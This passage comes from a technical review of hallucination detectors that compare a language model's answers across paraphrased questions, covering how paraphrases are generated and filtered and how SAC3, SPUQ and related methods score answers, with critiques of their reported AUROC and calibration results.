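| Zhang and colleagues | A GPT model | 10 | None | Equivalence question |
| Gao and colleagues | ChatGPT | k | Keep questions as questions | Lower weight for distant wordings |
| Lunardi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 5 | No negations, keep questions as questions, complete fragments | No filter |
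| Faghih and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | A random structural tip or a tone | Three filters |

Asking for the whole list of paraphrases in one call saves calls and can help the model avoid repeating itself. This matters for Zhang and colleagues, who generate paraphrases at temperature 0, where ten separate calls would return much the same text. Lunardi and colleagues found no sign that later paraphrases in a list are more strained than earlier ones. Average accuracy across their 34 models was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase.

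Faghih and colleagues get varied paraphrases by varying the instructions. Some prompts include a structural tip, such as reordering clauses, substituting safe synonyms or switching between active and passive voice. Others specify a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive, and forbid any change of meaning.

The ban on negations prevents a common error, in which rewording a question reverses its correct answer. If "Is 3691 a prime number?" becomes "Is 3691 not a prime number?", a model that correctly identifies the number as prime should change its answer from "yes" to "no", and a check that compares only the answers would count this as a contradiction. Zhang and colleagues allow such rewordings and compare each question together with its answer, so a "yes" to one version can match a "no" to its opposite. The ban is awkward when the original question already contains a negation, as in "Which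 of these animals is not a mammal?", which is hard to reword naturally without one.

Telling the paraphraser to complete fragments in a natural way looks riskier. One of the six question sets, HellaSwag, gives the start of a passage and asks the model to choose the right continuation from four options. A paraphraser that completes the passage could add its own ending, and the options would then follow a different text from the one they were written for.

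A paraphrase can also make a question easier or harder without changing its answer. Zhang and colleagues give "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" as a variant of the prime-number question. The two are logically equivalent, but the second spells out the definition of a prime, giving the model the condition to check. In their example, the model answers the original wrongly and the variant correctly. The disagreement correctly casts doubt on the first answer, but it doesn't show that the model was sensitive to wording alone.

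### Should the tested model write its own paraphrases?

Yang and colleagues reword questions with a separate instance of the model under test, so a user needs access to only one system. The instance that answers receives the reworded question but not the conversation that produced it. They also withhold the multiple-choice options from the instance that rewords, so that the options can't bias the new wording.

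When the same model writes and answers the paraphrases, it may misread a term in the question, write the misreading into all the paraphrases, and then answer them consistently. A weak model may also write poor paraphrases. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with greedy decoding fell by an average of 16 points for Mistral 7B, 13 for Llama 2 7B and 5 for Llama 2 13B. The largest model may have written better paraphrases or coped better with bad ones. The results can't separate these explanations because each model answered its own paraphrases.

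With an outside paraphraser, every tested model can answer the same questions, which makes comparisons between models fairer. Gao and colleagues used ChatGPT to reword questions for all five models they tested, including ChatGPT itself. Faghih and colleagues similarly used GPT-4.1-mini, which was also one of the 13 models they tested. GPT-4.1-mini had no obvious advantage from answering its own paraphrases. Its majority grade across paraphrases differed from its grade on the original question less often than GPT-4.1's did on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but more often on TruthfulQA.

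Neither Yang and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues compared a model's own paraphrases with another model's on the same questions. An outside paraphraser seems the better default for checking a single answer, because it is less likely to misread the question in the same way as the answering model.

### Four checks on a paraphrase

The simplest check is to ask a language model whether two questions mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues do this for each paraphrase and discard those that fail. Faghih and colleagues use a more detailed prompt, which asks GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the questions carry the same assumptions, could replace each other in context and could be given the same answer. The model must reply with only "YES" or "NO". The detail matters because a vague question about equivalence leaves the model to decide whether a small change counts.

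Two-way entailment, which Farquhar and colleagues use to group answers, can also filter paraphrased questions. Faghih and colleagues use a small classifier, BART-large-MNLI, to estimate the probability that one text follows from another, and they keep a paraphrase only if the score is at least 0.75 in both directions. Both directions matter because the original doesn't imply a paraphrase that adds a detail, and a paraphrase that drops a condition doesn't imply the original.

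Strictly speaking, one question can't entail another, because questions are neither true nor false. The classifier in effect treats "Will it rain?" as the statement "It will rain." It is useful here mainly because it comes from a different developer than GPT-4.1-mini. A model that judges its own paraphrases may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

These two checks would both accept an exact copy of the original, so Faghih and colleagues also cap the number of shared words:

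Overlap = shared words / words in the shorter text

A paraphrase is kept only if its overlap with the original question is below 0.8. The overlap formula ignores word order and divides by the length of the shorter text, so adding words to an otherwise intact question doesn't lower the score.

Finally, people can check a sample of the paraphrases. For Faghih and colleagues, five annotators judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the automatic pipeline on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from the MATH-500 mathematics set and 92.4% from GSM8K. The lower figures for mathematics make sense, since a word problem contains more quantities and conditions that a paraphrase can change.

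One bad paraphrase is enough to create a false disagreement, so even 92.4% agreement can be too low. Suppose that 7.6% of GSM8K paraphrases ask something different from the original, and that each question has eight paraphrases. If the flaws were independent, about 47% of questions (1 − 0.924⁸) would have at least one bad paraphrase. At 98% agreement, 15% would. Flaws probably cluster on awkward questions, which would lower both figures, but agreement per pair still overstates how many questions have only good paraphrases.

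Lunardi and colleagues did not filter their paraphrases and left manual checks to future work. As evidence of the paraphrases' quality, they report that each added paraphrase raised the number of distinct model answers per question, and that adding the paraphrases in reverse order produced nearly the same curves. This is weak evidence because the number of distinct answers can never fall as more answers come in, and paraphrases that changed the meaning would also raise it.

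### One question through the pipeline

The question about Jay-Z and Kendrick Lamar shows how the checks work together. The original, "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?", has ten words if "Jay-Z" counts as one. Faghih and colleagues apply the overlap cap first, then the judge and the entailment test. The overlaps below follow from their formula, while the verdicts are what a reliable judge and classifier should return:

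| Candidate | Overlap | Same question? | Entailment both ways? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Before Kendrick Lamar, will Jay-Z reach the age of 60?" | 1.0 | – | – | Rejected as a near copy |
| "Is it possible that Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" | 0.6 | No | – | Rejected by the judge |
| "Will the American rapper Jay-Z turn 60 sooner than Kendrick Lamar?" | 0.6 | Yes | No | Rejected by the entailment test |
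| "Is Jay-Z going to turn 60 sooner than Kendrick Lamar?" | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | Kept |

The second candidate fails because it asks only about a possibility. The third fails the entailment test because the original doesn't mention that Jay-Z is an American rapper, though a classifier that learned this fact in training might pass it anyway. A judge might also reasonably accept it, since it has the same answer as the original. Rejecting it doesn't help error detection, because the added detail is true and doesn't affect the answer. But the same test would also catch a false detail, which could mislead the model.

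The fourth candidate shares only the two names and the number with the original. A real run would continue with more tips and tones. On GSM8K, the run kept an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question.

### Diversity against fidelity

The first two candidates in the table come from Gao and colleagues' original example. Their other two paraphrases would also fail, because the version with "hit the age of 60" has an overlap of 0.9 and the version beginning "Is it likely that" changes the question. The pipeline would therefore discard all four paraphrases that exposed GPT-3's error. The biggest loss would be the first candidate, which keeps every word of the original in a different order and still changed GPT-3's answer from "No" to "Yes". Reordering clauses, one of Faghih and colleagues' own structural tips, tends to produce this kind of paraphrase.

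Word overlap is thus an unreliable guide to how much a paraphrase will affect the model. It is no better as a guide to meaning. Replacing "before" with "after" reverses the question but changes only one word in ten. The cap would reject this version, but Gao and colleagues give more weight to answers from prompts that resemble the original. If the similarity score is based on shared words, the reversed question would get a high weight.

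On average, though, larger changes seem to be more informative. Gao and colleagues compared paraphrasing with two methods that leave the question unchanged, adding filler tokens and altering the system message. Paraphrasing gave the best calibration in more than half of their tests. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) likewise treats paraphrases close to their source as having limited value, and cites earlier work in which more diverse paraphrases often made models more robust.

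The temperature at which the paraphraser runs gives a more direct view of the trade-off. A higher temperature produces more varied wordings and more mistakes. Yang and colleagues ran each rule with Mistral 7B at both 1.0 and 1.5, once with greedy answers and once with sampled ones. These are the results on ARC-Easy:

| Rule | Accuracy at 1.0 | Accuracy at 1.5 | AUROC at 1.0 | AUROC at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
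| Reword | 0.753 | 0.694 | 0.931 | 0.941 |
| Rephrase | 0.789 | 0.678 | 0.911 | 0.953 |
| Paraphrase | 0.753 | 0.663 | 0.922 | 0.943 |
| Expansion | 0.742 | 0.630 | 0.936 | 0.942 |

On the easiest question set, the higher temperature improved error detection (measured by AUROC) and reduced accuracy with every rule. On the two harder sets, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, but AUROC rose in only three. Across all twelve comparisons, the higher temperature lowered accuracy by about eight points and raised AUROC by less than 0.01. So more diverse paraphrases aren't always worth the loss of accuracy, at least when a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 writes them and nobody filters them.

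The comparison also weakens the ranking of the four rules, because the differences in accuracy that seemed to come from the rules came largely from the temperature. In the greedy tests, Mistral reworded and expanded at a temperature of 1.0 but rephrased and paraphrased at 1.5, and rewording and expanding kept more accuracy. In the sampled tests, both the temperatures and the ranking were reversed.

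Stricter filters can discard sound paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues added a second judge on GSM8K and kept only the paraphrases that both judges accepted, which raised agreement with the human annotators to about 97.7%. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30. With GPT-5.4-mini it fell to 4.37, meaning that GPT-5.4-mini rejected almost half of the paraphrases GPT-4.1-mini had accepted. The annotators had disagreed with the pipeline on only 7.6% of GSM8K pairs, which suggests that most of the paraphrases GPT-5.4-mini rejected were sound. Someone using a judge this strict may need to generate twice as many candidates to end up with the same number of paraphrases.

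Even with a single judge, Faghih and colleagues regard their measurements as lower bounds on how much models vary, because real users word their questions more freely than the filters allow. Similarly, if only mild paraphrases pass a detector's filters, agreement among the answers is weaker evidence that the original answer is right.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) tries to get both properties by training small models to write paraphrases, using feedback from a model that answers them. Training has two stages, one of them to stabilise meaning. In its tests, the paraphraser samples at random to explore different wordings, while the answering model runs without sampling. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if a judge has accepted the paraphrase as equivalent. The judge's mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary pipeline, because a paraphraser that learns from the answering model's errors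 could learn to write questions that the judge wrongly accepts.

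## How does comparing answers across paraphrases expose a false one?

SAC3 (semantic-aware cross-check consistency), a detector by Zhang and colleagues, checks an answer by counting how many of the model's answers to sound paraphrases of the question contradict the original one. Other researchers have since used SAC3 as a baseline for their own detectors.

### From paraphrases to a score

SAC3 starts with the original question, the answer to be checked and k paraphrases. It then takes four steps:

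1. The model under test answers each paraphrase n times.
2. SAC3 joins every new answer to the paraphrase that produced it, which gives n × k question-answer pairs.
3. A language model acts as judge and decides whether each new pair is semantically equivalent to the original pair.
4. SAC3 records a 0 for each "Yes" from the judge and a 1 for each "No", and averages the results.

As a formula:

Score = (1 / (n × k)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ C(P₀, Pᵢⱼ)

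P₀ is the original question with its answer, Pᵢⱼ is paraphrase j with its i-th answer, and C is the judge's verdict, 0 or 1. A score of 0 means every new answer agreed with the original, and 1 means none did. Zhang and colleagues used ten paraphrases with one answer each, so their score is the share of paraphrases whose answer contradicts the original. Their resampling baseline uses the same formula with ten fresh answers to the original question.

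The score depends on the original answer. Suppose seven of ten paraphrases get the answer "No" and three get "Yes". An original "No" then scores 0.3, and an original "Yes" scores 0.7. The semantic entropy of the ten new answers is the same in both cases.

### Why the judge needs the question too

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT repeatedly gives the wrong answer to "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" The correct answer is "Yes", since pi is about 3.14. The reversed question, "Is pi larger than 3.2?", depends on the same fact, but its correct answer is "No".

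If two questions ask opposite things, a judge given only the answers would report a contradiction when the model got both right. It would report agreement when the model said "No" to both, even though those answers contradict each other. A model that tends to say "No" could pass every check of this kind.

Paraphrasing models can reword a yes-or-no question so that its correct answer flips. In the worked example in Zhang and colleagues' code repository, GPT-3.5 turns "is 3691 a prime number?" into five new questions. One of them, "Are there any factors of 3691 other than 1 and itself?", needs the opposite answer.

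The scoring command in that example passes along the original question, the original answer and the new answers, but not the new questions. Unless the program gets the new questions some other way, the judge has only the original question to read each new answer against. A full sentence such as "3691 is a prime number" would still be clear, but a bare "No" could be misread.

### Is 3691 a prime number?

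Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of whether 3691 is prime. The model's original answer is that it is not prime because 7 and 13 divide it, but neither number does.

| Prompt | Answer | Equivalent to the original pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, asked again | No, 7 and 13 divide it | Yes |
| Original question, asked again | No, 7 and 19 divide it | Yes |
| "Is the number 3691 prime?" | Yes | No |
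| "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" | Yes | No |
| "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" | Yes | No |

The resampling score is 0 and the paraphrase score is 1, so only the paraphrases expose the error. The second supposed divisor does change from 13 to 19 across the resamples, which is a small clue, but the judge doesn't count it because the verdict is still "No". The only paraphrase that doesn't hint at how to check the answer is "Is the number 3691 prime?" But it shares four of its five words with the original, so the overlap cap that Faghih and colleagues use would have rejected it as a near copy.

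Resampling did better in another run of the same question in the code repository. Zhang and colleagues supplied the false answer "No, it is not a prime number" and collected five resamples and five paraphrased answers from GPT-3.5. Four of the five resamples stated that 3691 is prime, for a score of 0.8. Three of the paraphrased answers also stated this. The fourth gave 7 and 527 as divisors (their product is 3689), and the fifth only explained that a number with other factors would not be prime.

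The judge counted that non-answer as agreement with "No", which gave a paraphrase score of 0.6. Leaving it out would have given 0.75, and counting it as a disagreement would have given 0.8. A checker therefore needs a rule for replies that don't answer the question, especially with models that often give them.

### The results on GPT-3.5

Zhang and colleagues tested SAC3 on four sets of questions. One set asks whether randomly chosen primes between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. Another asks about senators and their colleges, and the answer is always no. The other two contain open-ended questions from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, which requires several steps of reasoning.

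| Question set | Size | Where the false answers come from | AUROC, resampling | AUROC, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 500 | Written by the researchers | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| Senators | 500 | Written by the researchers | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA | 250 | GPT-3.5 | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Natural Questions | 250 | GPT-3.5 | 0.705 | 0.772 |

Results improved as the number of paraphrases rose from two to ten, but levelled off after about five. Zhang and colleagues suggest using two to four in practice. In a smaller test in their repository, on 100 of the HotpotQA questions, results did not improve with more samples. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.68 with 3, 5, 10 or 15 samples, well below the 0.813 in the paper.

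When a second model, Guanaco-33B, answered the questions instead, the AUROC rose to 0.880 on HotpotQA but fell to 0.727 on Natural Questions.

### Could a lean towards "Yes" produce the score?

The near-perfect results on the two yes-or-no sets are much less impressive than they look. Every number in the first set is prime, so the right answer is always "Yes" and the researchers' false answer is always "No". A model that can't do arithmetic but says "Yes" to every paraphrase would contradict every false answer and confirm every true one, for an AUROC of 1.0, provided that no paraphrase reverses the question. A model that always said "No" would do equally well on the senator questions.

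GPT-3.5's replies about senators suggest that this is a real risk. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, the model first answers that Quentin Burdick of North Dakota went to MIT, but it replies to one paraphrase that it is "not aware of any US senators from North Dakota" who did. A cautious model could say that about any state and college, even if such a senator existed.

A better test would include questions with the opposite answer, such as whether 3693 is prime (it is 3 × 1231). If GPT-3.5 also said "Yes" to reworded versions of that question, the check would wrongly flag a correct "No". Zhang and colleagues defend the written-in answers by noting that most of GPT-3.5's own replies to these questions took the same form. That makes the false answers realistic, but the right answer is still the same for every question.

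In another version of the experiment, every answer was false, and an answer counted as caught if its score passed 0.5. Paraphrasing caught 93.2% of the false answers about primes, while resampling caught 48.2%. For answers about senators, the figures were 97.0% and 29.6%. Because this version had no true answers, it couldn't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every answer would score 100%.

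The later tests on GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, seem to have the same defect. The paper describes them as using an even mix of true and false answers, but its comparison figures for GPT-3.5 are identical to those from the all-false version. Paraphrasing caught 61.6% of the false senator answers with GPT-4 and 66.3% with PaLM 2, compared with 97.0% with GPT-3.5. Resampling caught under 20% with both GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

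In the yes-or-no sets, GPT-3.5 often repeated "No" when asked the same question again about whether a number was prime, but switched to "Yes" when the question was reworded, so its answers depended on the wording. These results don't show whether its answers to the reworded questions were right because the model knew something about the number.

### Two changes at once

The two methods also differ in temperature. Zhang and colleagues drew their resamples at temperature 1.0 but used 0 when working with paraphrases, and the example in their repository also uses 0 for answering the paraphrases. Some of the difference between the methods' results could therefore come from the temperature rather than the wording.

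Suppose the correct answer to a question about a prime number is "Yes", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 however the question is worded. At temperature 1, about six in ten resamples contradict a false "No" written in as the answer, and about four in ten contradict a correct "Yes". With ten resamples, the contradiction rates for false and correct answers overlap, and the AUROC is about 0.81. At temperature 0, the model always says "Yes", so every paraphrase contradicts the "No" and confirms the "Yes", and the AUROC is 1.0. Paraphrasing therefore appears to detect errors better than resampling, but the difference comes from the temperature, because the wording has no effect.

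This can't explain the whole gain on the yes-or-no sets. Resampling caught 48.2% of the false answers about primes, which suggests "Yes" was GPT-3.5's more likely answer for only about half of the numbers under the original wording. Lowering the temperature would leave its answers for the other half unchanged, but paraphrasing caught 93.2%. On the open-ended sets, the gains are only about 0.07, and temperature could explain much of them. In Cox and colleagues' six-answer tests on GPT-3.5, which kept the temperature fixed, paraphrasing raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06.

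### The open-ended questions

HotpotQA and Natural Questions give a fairer test because the right answers vary and GPT-3.5 made the errors itself. People labelled each answer by comparing it with the known correct answer. But each set has only 250 answers. If half are false, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so a single gain of 0.07 could be partly luck.

Paraphrasing also improved on resampling with GPT-4, by 0.075 on HotpotQA and 0.066 on Natural Questions, and with PaLM 2, by 0.070 and 0.048. But Zhang and colleagues describe labelling only GPT-3.5's answers, so the other two models may have been checking those answers instead of their own. That would mix the effect of rewording with the effect of asking a different model.

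Paraphrasing's advantage over resampling also shrinks with a finer score. Zhang and colleagues had the judge state how likely its verdict was to be correct, and used those probabilities in an alternative score. On HotpotQA, resampling's result rose from 0.742 to 0.770 while paraphrasing's barely changed (0.813 to 0.814), so the advantage fell from 0.071 to 0.044. On Natural Questions, it fell from 0.067 to 0.058.

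### What other researchers found

The closest thing to a fair rematch gives each method five answers. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (2024) compares asking the same question five times with asking five equivalent questions once each, a simpler relative of SAC3. The resampling method returns the majority answer, or abstains if no answer appears three times. The questions come from five sets, including TruthfulQA and questions about obscure people and things. From the published rates, we can work out what happened to every hundred questions:

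| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, same question | 71.7 | 15.4 | 12.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, equivalent questions | 69.3 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, same question | 76.6 | 19.9 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, equivalent questions | 74.9 | 16.7 | 8.4 |

With Llama, rewording removed 3.2 wrong answers and 1.7 right ones per hundred questions, which is worthwhile for anyone who minds a wrong answer more than no answer. With Claude, it removed 2.4 right answers per hundred and no wrong ones. Both models are from 2024, and neither result comes near the gains SAC3 reported on the yes-or-no sets.

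A later comparison, in *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable still. The paper tests SAC3's paraphrase score against its own method, ConFactCheck, and two versions of SelfCheckGPT, the resampling method by Manakul and colleagues. One version of SelfCheckGPT asks a language model whether the resamples support the answer, and the other builds multiple-choice questions from the answer. ConFactCheck picks out the key facts in an answer, writes a question about each one and checks whether the model gives the same fact again.

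The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging changes. A larger area is better, and random guessing gives an area equal to the share of answers that are false, not 0.5.

| Question set and model | SAC3 | SelfCheckGPT, multiple choice | SelfCheckGPT, prompt | ConFactCheck |
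|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WebQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| WebQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

SAC3 scored lower than the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT in five of the six tests, and it may have done little better than chance in some of them. Gupta and colleagues report error rates of 46% to 69% on the same question sets for a third family of models, Phi-3. If Llama and Qwen made errors about as often, a score of 0.59 would be close to what flagging answers at random achieves.

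Still, the comparison favored SelfCheckGPT, which had 20 resamples per question, while SAC3 had five paraphrases, or only two according to an appendix. Gupta and colleagues generated the original answers at temperature 1, which adds random errors to the ones a model makes every time, and resampling is good at catching random errors. They also describe applying preset thresholds to SAC3's score. If they evaluated the resulting verdicts rather than the score, they discarded the information about how strongly the answers disagreed.

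The two versions of SelfCheckGPT used the same number of resamples but scored 0.58 and 0.76 on Natural Questions with Llama, so the method of comparing answers can matter at least as much as the choice of prompts. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025), which also rewords the question but doesn't test SAC3, supports this. When its components are tested separately, rewording brings modest gains, while a better way of grouping answers by meaning brings most of the improvement, up to 16% in AUROC.

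Any score built on a few yes-or-no verdicts is also prone to ties. With five paraphrases and one answer each, SAC3's score can take only six values, so many right and wrong answers get the same score, and AUROC counts each tied pair as half a success. *Anchor and Check* (2026) shows how much ties can matter for resampling. Across 48 combinations of task and model, using the model's stated confidence to break ties raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy with three samples from 0.733 to 0.808. With ten samples, the increase was smaller, from 0.784 to 0.829.

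*Anchor and Check* also includes a SAC3-style baseline, which compares the original answer with the same model's output for an alternative prompt and a second model's output for both prompts. Only the first comparison changes the prompt but not the model, so the baseline's overall score can't isolate the effect of rewording.

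## How are perturbed prompts turned into a confidence score?

SAC3 counts every paraphrase equally and classes each new answer as either contradicting the original answer or not. Gao and colleagues' SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification) allows partial agreement and gives some paraphrases more weight than others. It outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which should match how often the model is right.

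### SPUQ step by step

1. The checker makes k perturbed versions of the prompt, using paraphrases, filler tokens or a changed system message, and may change the temperature as well.
2. The model answers the original prompt and each perturbed prompt once, which gives k + 1 answers.
3. The checker combines the answers into one number, c.

There are two ways to do the third step. One compares the original answer with each of the others:

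c = Σ wᵢ × s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here y₀ is the answer to the original prompt x₀, yᵢ is the answer to the perturbed prompt xᵢ, and both sums run over the k perturbed prompts. The function s measures the similarity of two texts, and the weight wᵢ is s(x₀, xᵢ), the similarity of the two prompts. Gao and colleagues chose these weights to limit the effect of bad paraphrases. Majority voting is a special case in which s is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, all weights are 1, and the most common answer replaces y₀.

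ROUGE-L gave the best calibration of the three similarity measures tested. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, then divides twice the sequence's length by the total number of words in the two texts.

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to "What is the capital city of Australia?" and then answers four paraphrases:

| Paraphrase | Weight (ROUGE-L) | Answer | Match with "Sydney" |
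|---|---|---|---|
| "What city is the capital of Australia?" | 0.86 | Sydney | 1 |
| "Which city is the capital of Australia?" | 0.71 | Sydney | 1 |
| "From which city is Australia governed?" | 0.31 | Canberra | 0 |
| "Where does Australia have its capital?" | 0.15 | Canberra | 0 |

The confidence is (0.86 + 0.71) / (0.86 + 0.71 + 0.31 + 0.15), or 0.77, compared with 0.50 under equal weights. The weights raise confidence in the wrong answer because the paraphrases closest to the original are also the most likely to repeat its error. Weighting protects against bad paraphrases but weakens the evidence from the paraphrases that differ most from the original.

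The other way to combine the answers ignores whether they agree. It averages the model's own confidence in each one:

c = [c(x₀, y₀) + c(x₁, y₁) + … + c(xₖ, yₖ)] / (k + 1)

Each individual confidence can be a likelihood, if the developer reveals it, or a confidence that the model states after answering. Gao and colleagues accept a number or a word, and convert "low", "medium" and "high" to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

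This average can miss the errors that rewording is supposed to reveal. On the Jay-Z question, GPT-3 gave conflicting answers with likelihoods between 83% and 97%, so the average would be 92% for a wrong answer. But Gao and colleagues found that neither way of combining the answers was best in every test, and they recommend trying both.

### How much of SPUQ's gain comes from rewording?

Gao and colleagues tested SPUQ on GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of PaLM 2, all long since superseded. They used four question sets: StrategyQA and BoolQ, which have yes-or-no answers, and CoQA and TruthfulQA, which have free-text answers. The baselines were resampling, the model's stated confidence and, for GPT-3 only, the likelihood of the answer. SPUQ's ECE was about 50% lower on average, with reductions of 30% to 70% depending on the model and the questions. On XSUM, a set of news articles to summarise,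 SPUQ lowered ECE relative to resampling from 0.393 to 0.214 for GPT-3 and from 0.406 to 0.209 for ChatGPT.

A large fall in ECE is easier to achieve when the baseline is badly overconfident, because anything that lowers confidence will help. But SPUQ's confidence also correlated best with accuracy in most cases, so SPUQ did more than lower every score.

Part of ROUGE-L's advantage over the two measures based on meaning may also come from how the answers were graded. On the free-text question sets, Gao and colleagues graded answers by the words they shared with a reference answer, and ROUGE-L also counts shared words. A long, loosely worded answer would tend to score low on both, whether or not it was true.

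The correlation with accuracy improved with more perturbed prompts but levelled off at about five, much as SAC3's results did. Paraphrasing beat filler tokens and system messages in more than half of the tests.

Temperature accounts for some of the gain. Gao and colleagues started from a temperature of 0.7 and found that ECE tended to fall as they raised it, while picking temperatures at random didn't help. They chose the temperature, the perturbation and the way of combining answers on 30 labelled questions, and repeated this five times with different questions. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, all five rounds picked a higher temperature:

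| Change in temperature | Perturbation | Rounds that chose it | ECE | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | Paraphrase | 3 | 0.082 | 0.690 |
| +1.3 | Paraphrase | 1 | 0.102 | 0.670 |
| +1.3 | Filler tokens | 1 | 0.103 | 0.672 |

At the higher temperature, paraphrases and filler tokens gave almost the same results, which suggests that rewording the question added little there. This result comes from only one model and one question set. But the resampling baseline kept the original settings, and only its similarity measure could be chosen, so the 50% reduction isn't an estimate of the effect of rewording alone.

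The comparison also doesn't control for the number of model calls. SPUQ needs k + 1 answers, plus one call to write the paraphrases if it uses them, and Gao and colleagues don't report how many answers the resampling baseline used. Cox and colleagues' tests are better evidence about rewording because they fixed both the temperature and the number of answers. They found real but smaller gains.

### Pooling the answers before grouping them

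SPUQ's main formula compares every answer with the original one. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* instead measures how much the answers to the paraphrases vary. A language model writes paraphrases, and a filter keeps those whose embeddings have a cosine similarity to the original between 0.6 and 0.95, to exclude near copies and different questions. The model then answers three paraphrases eight times each at a temperature of 0.8. The method pools all 24 answers, groups them by meaning, and then computes the entropy.

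Pooling the answers before computing the entropy captures differences between wordings as well as differences between repeated answers to the same wording. For example, if all the answers to two of the paraphrases are "Sydney" and all the answers to the third are "Canberra", the entropy for each paraphrase is 0, so the average of the three is also 0. In the pool, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64.

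However, the answer to the original question isn't in the pool. If only the original wording triggers the error and every paraphrase gets the right answer, the entropy is 0, which suggests the wrong answer is reliable. SPUQ's main formula would instead give that answer a confidence of 0.

The method also changes how answers are grouped. It merges identical answers first, then answers with very similar embeddings, then answers that a small classifier judges to imply each other. Finally, it goes back over the borderline pairs. Two answers in the same group have a cost of

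1 − (0.3 × embedding similarity + 0.7 × entailment)

and two answers in different groups have a cost of

1 − 0.7 × contradiction

For example, a pair with a similarity of 0.9, an entailment score of 0.8 and a contradiction score of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.17 if both members are in the same group and 0.93 if they are in different groups. The method averages the penalties within groups and between groups, adds the two averages, and accepts a merge or split that lowers this total by more than 0.1.

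The experiments used 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from SQuAD, a reading test whose questions the models answered both with and without the relevant passage. These are the AUROCs when the two changes are made separately and together:

| Question set and model | Semantic entropy | With rewording only | With new grouping only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passage, Llama 3 8B | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.711 |
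| SQuAD with passage, Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| SQuAD without passage, Llama 3 8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| SQuAD without passage, Qwen3 14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |

The paper overstates the gains from rewording by calling them modest. Rewording by itself lowered the AUROC in three of the six settings and by about 0.01 on average, while the new grouping raised it in all six, by about 0.07 on average. Adding rewording to the new grouping clearly helped in only two settings, both with Qwen3 and no passage.

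Paraphrased prompts may lead the model to word its answers in more varied ways, which a weak grouping method would wrongly count as disagreement. This would explain why rewording did better once the grouping improved.

The best result, 0.887, was 0.038 higher than the strongest baseline in that setting. That baseline asks the model whether its answer is true. But when the passage was available, the spread of the answers' embeddings did about as well as the full method for Qwen3 (0.702 against 0.705) and better for Llama 3 (0.755 against 0.711).

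The paper doesn't state how many answers plain semantic entropy used. If it used fewer than 24, rewording had an advantage in the comparison but still did worse half the time.

### Tracing an answer back to its question

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures how well an answer identifies the question that produced it, whereas other methods usually measure how much the answers vary given the questions. If ten paraphrases all get the same answer, that answer doesn't help identify which paraphrase the model was responding to.

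They begin with a geometrical argument for perturbing prompts at all. Imagine that the truth is a smooth function f* of the input and the model is another smooth function f. Rewordings with the same meaning lie along a contour of f*, like points at the same height on a map. Nobody knows the value of f*, but if the checker can move along its contour, any change in f must be an error. For small random steps of size σ along the contour, Song and colleagues prove that

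Variance of f / σ² ≈ (slope of f)² × sin²θ

where θ is the angle between the directions in which f and f* rise fastest. If the directions coincide, the variance is zero. A prompt-agnostic error also gives zero variance, as with a model that always equals the truth plus 5.

The method itself works as follows:

1. A perturbation method writes variants of the question, nine of them in the main tests. The original makes ten.
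2. The model answers each of the ten questions several times.
3. For each pair of questions, an embedding model or an entailment classifier measures similarity. Dividing each row of the resulting table by its sum gives a table of probabilities, Pₓ, in which similar questions have a high chance of leading to each other.
4. The method picks one answer per question at random and makes the same kind of table for the answers, P_y.
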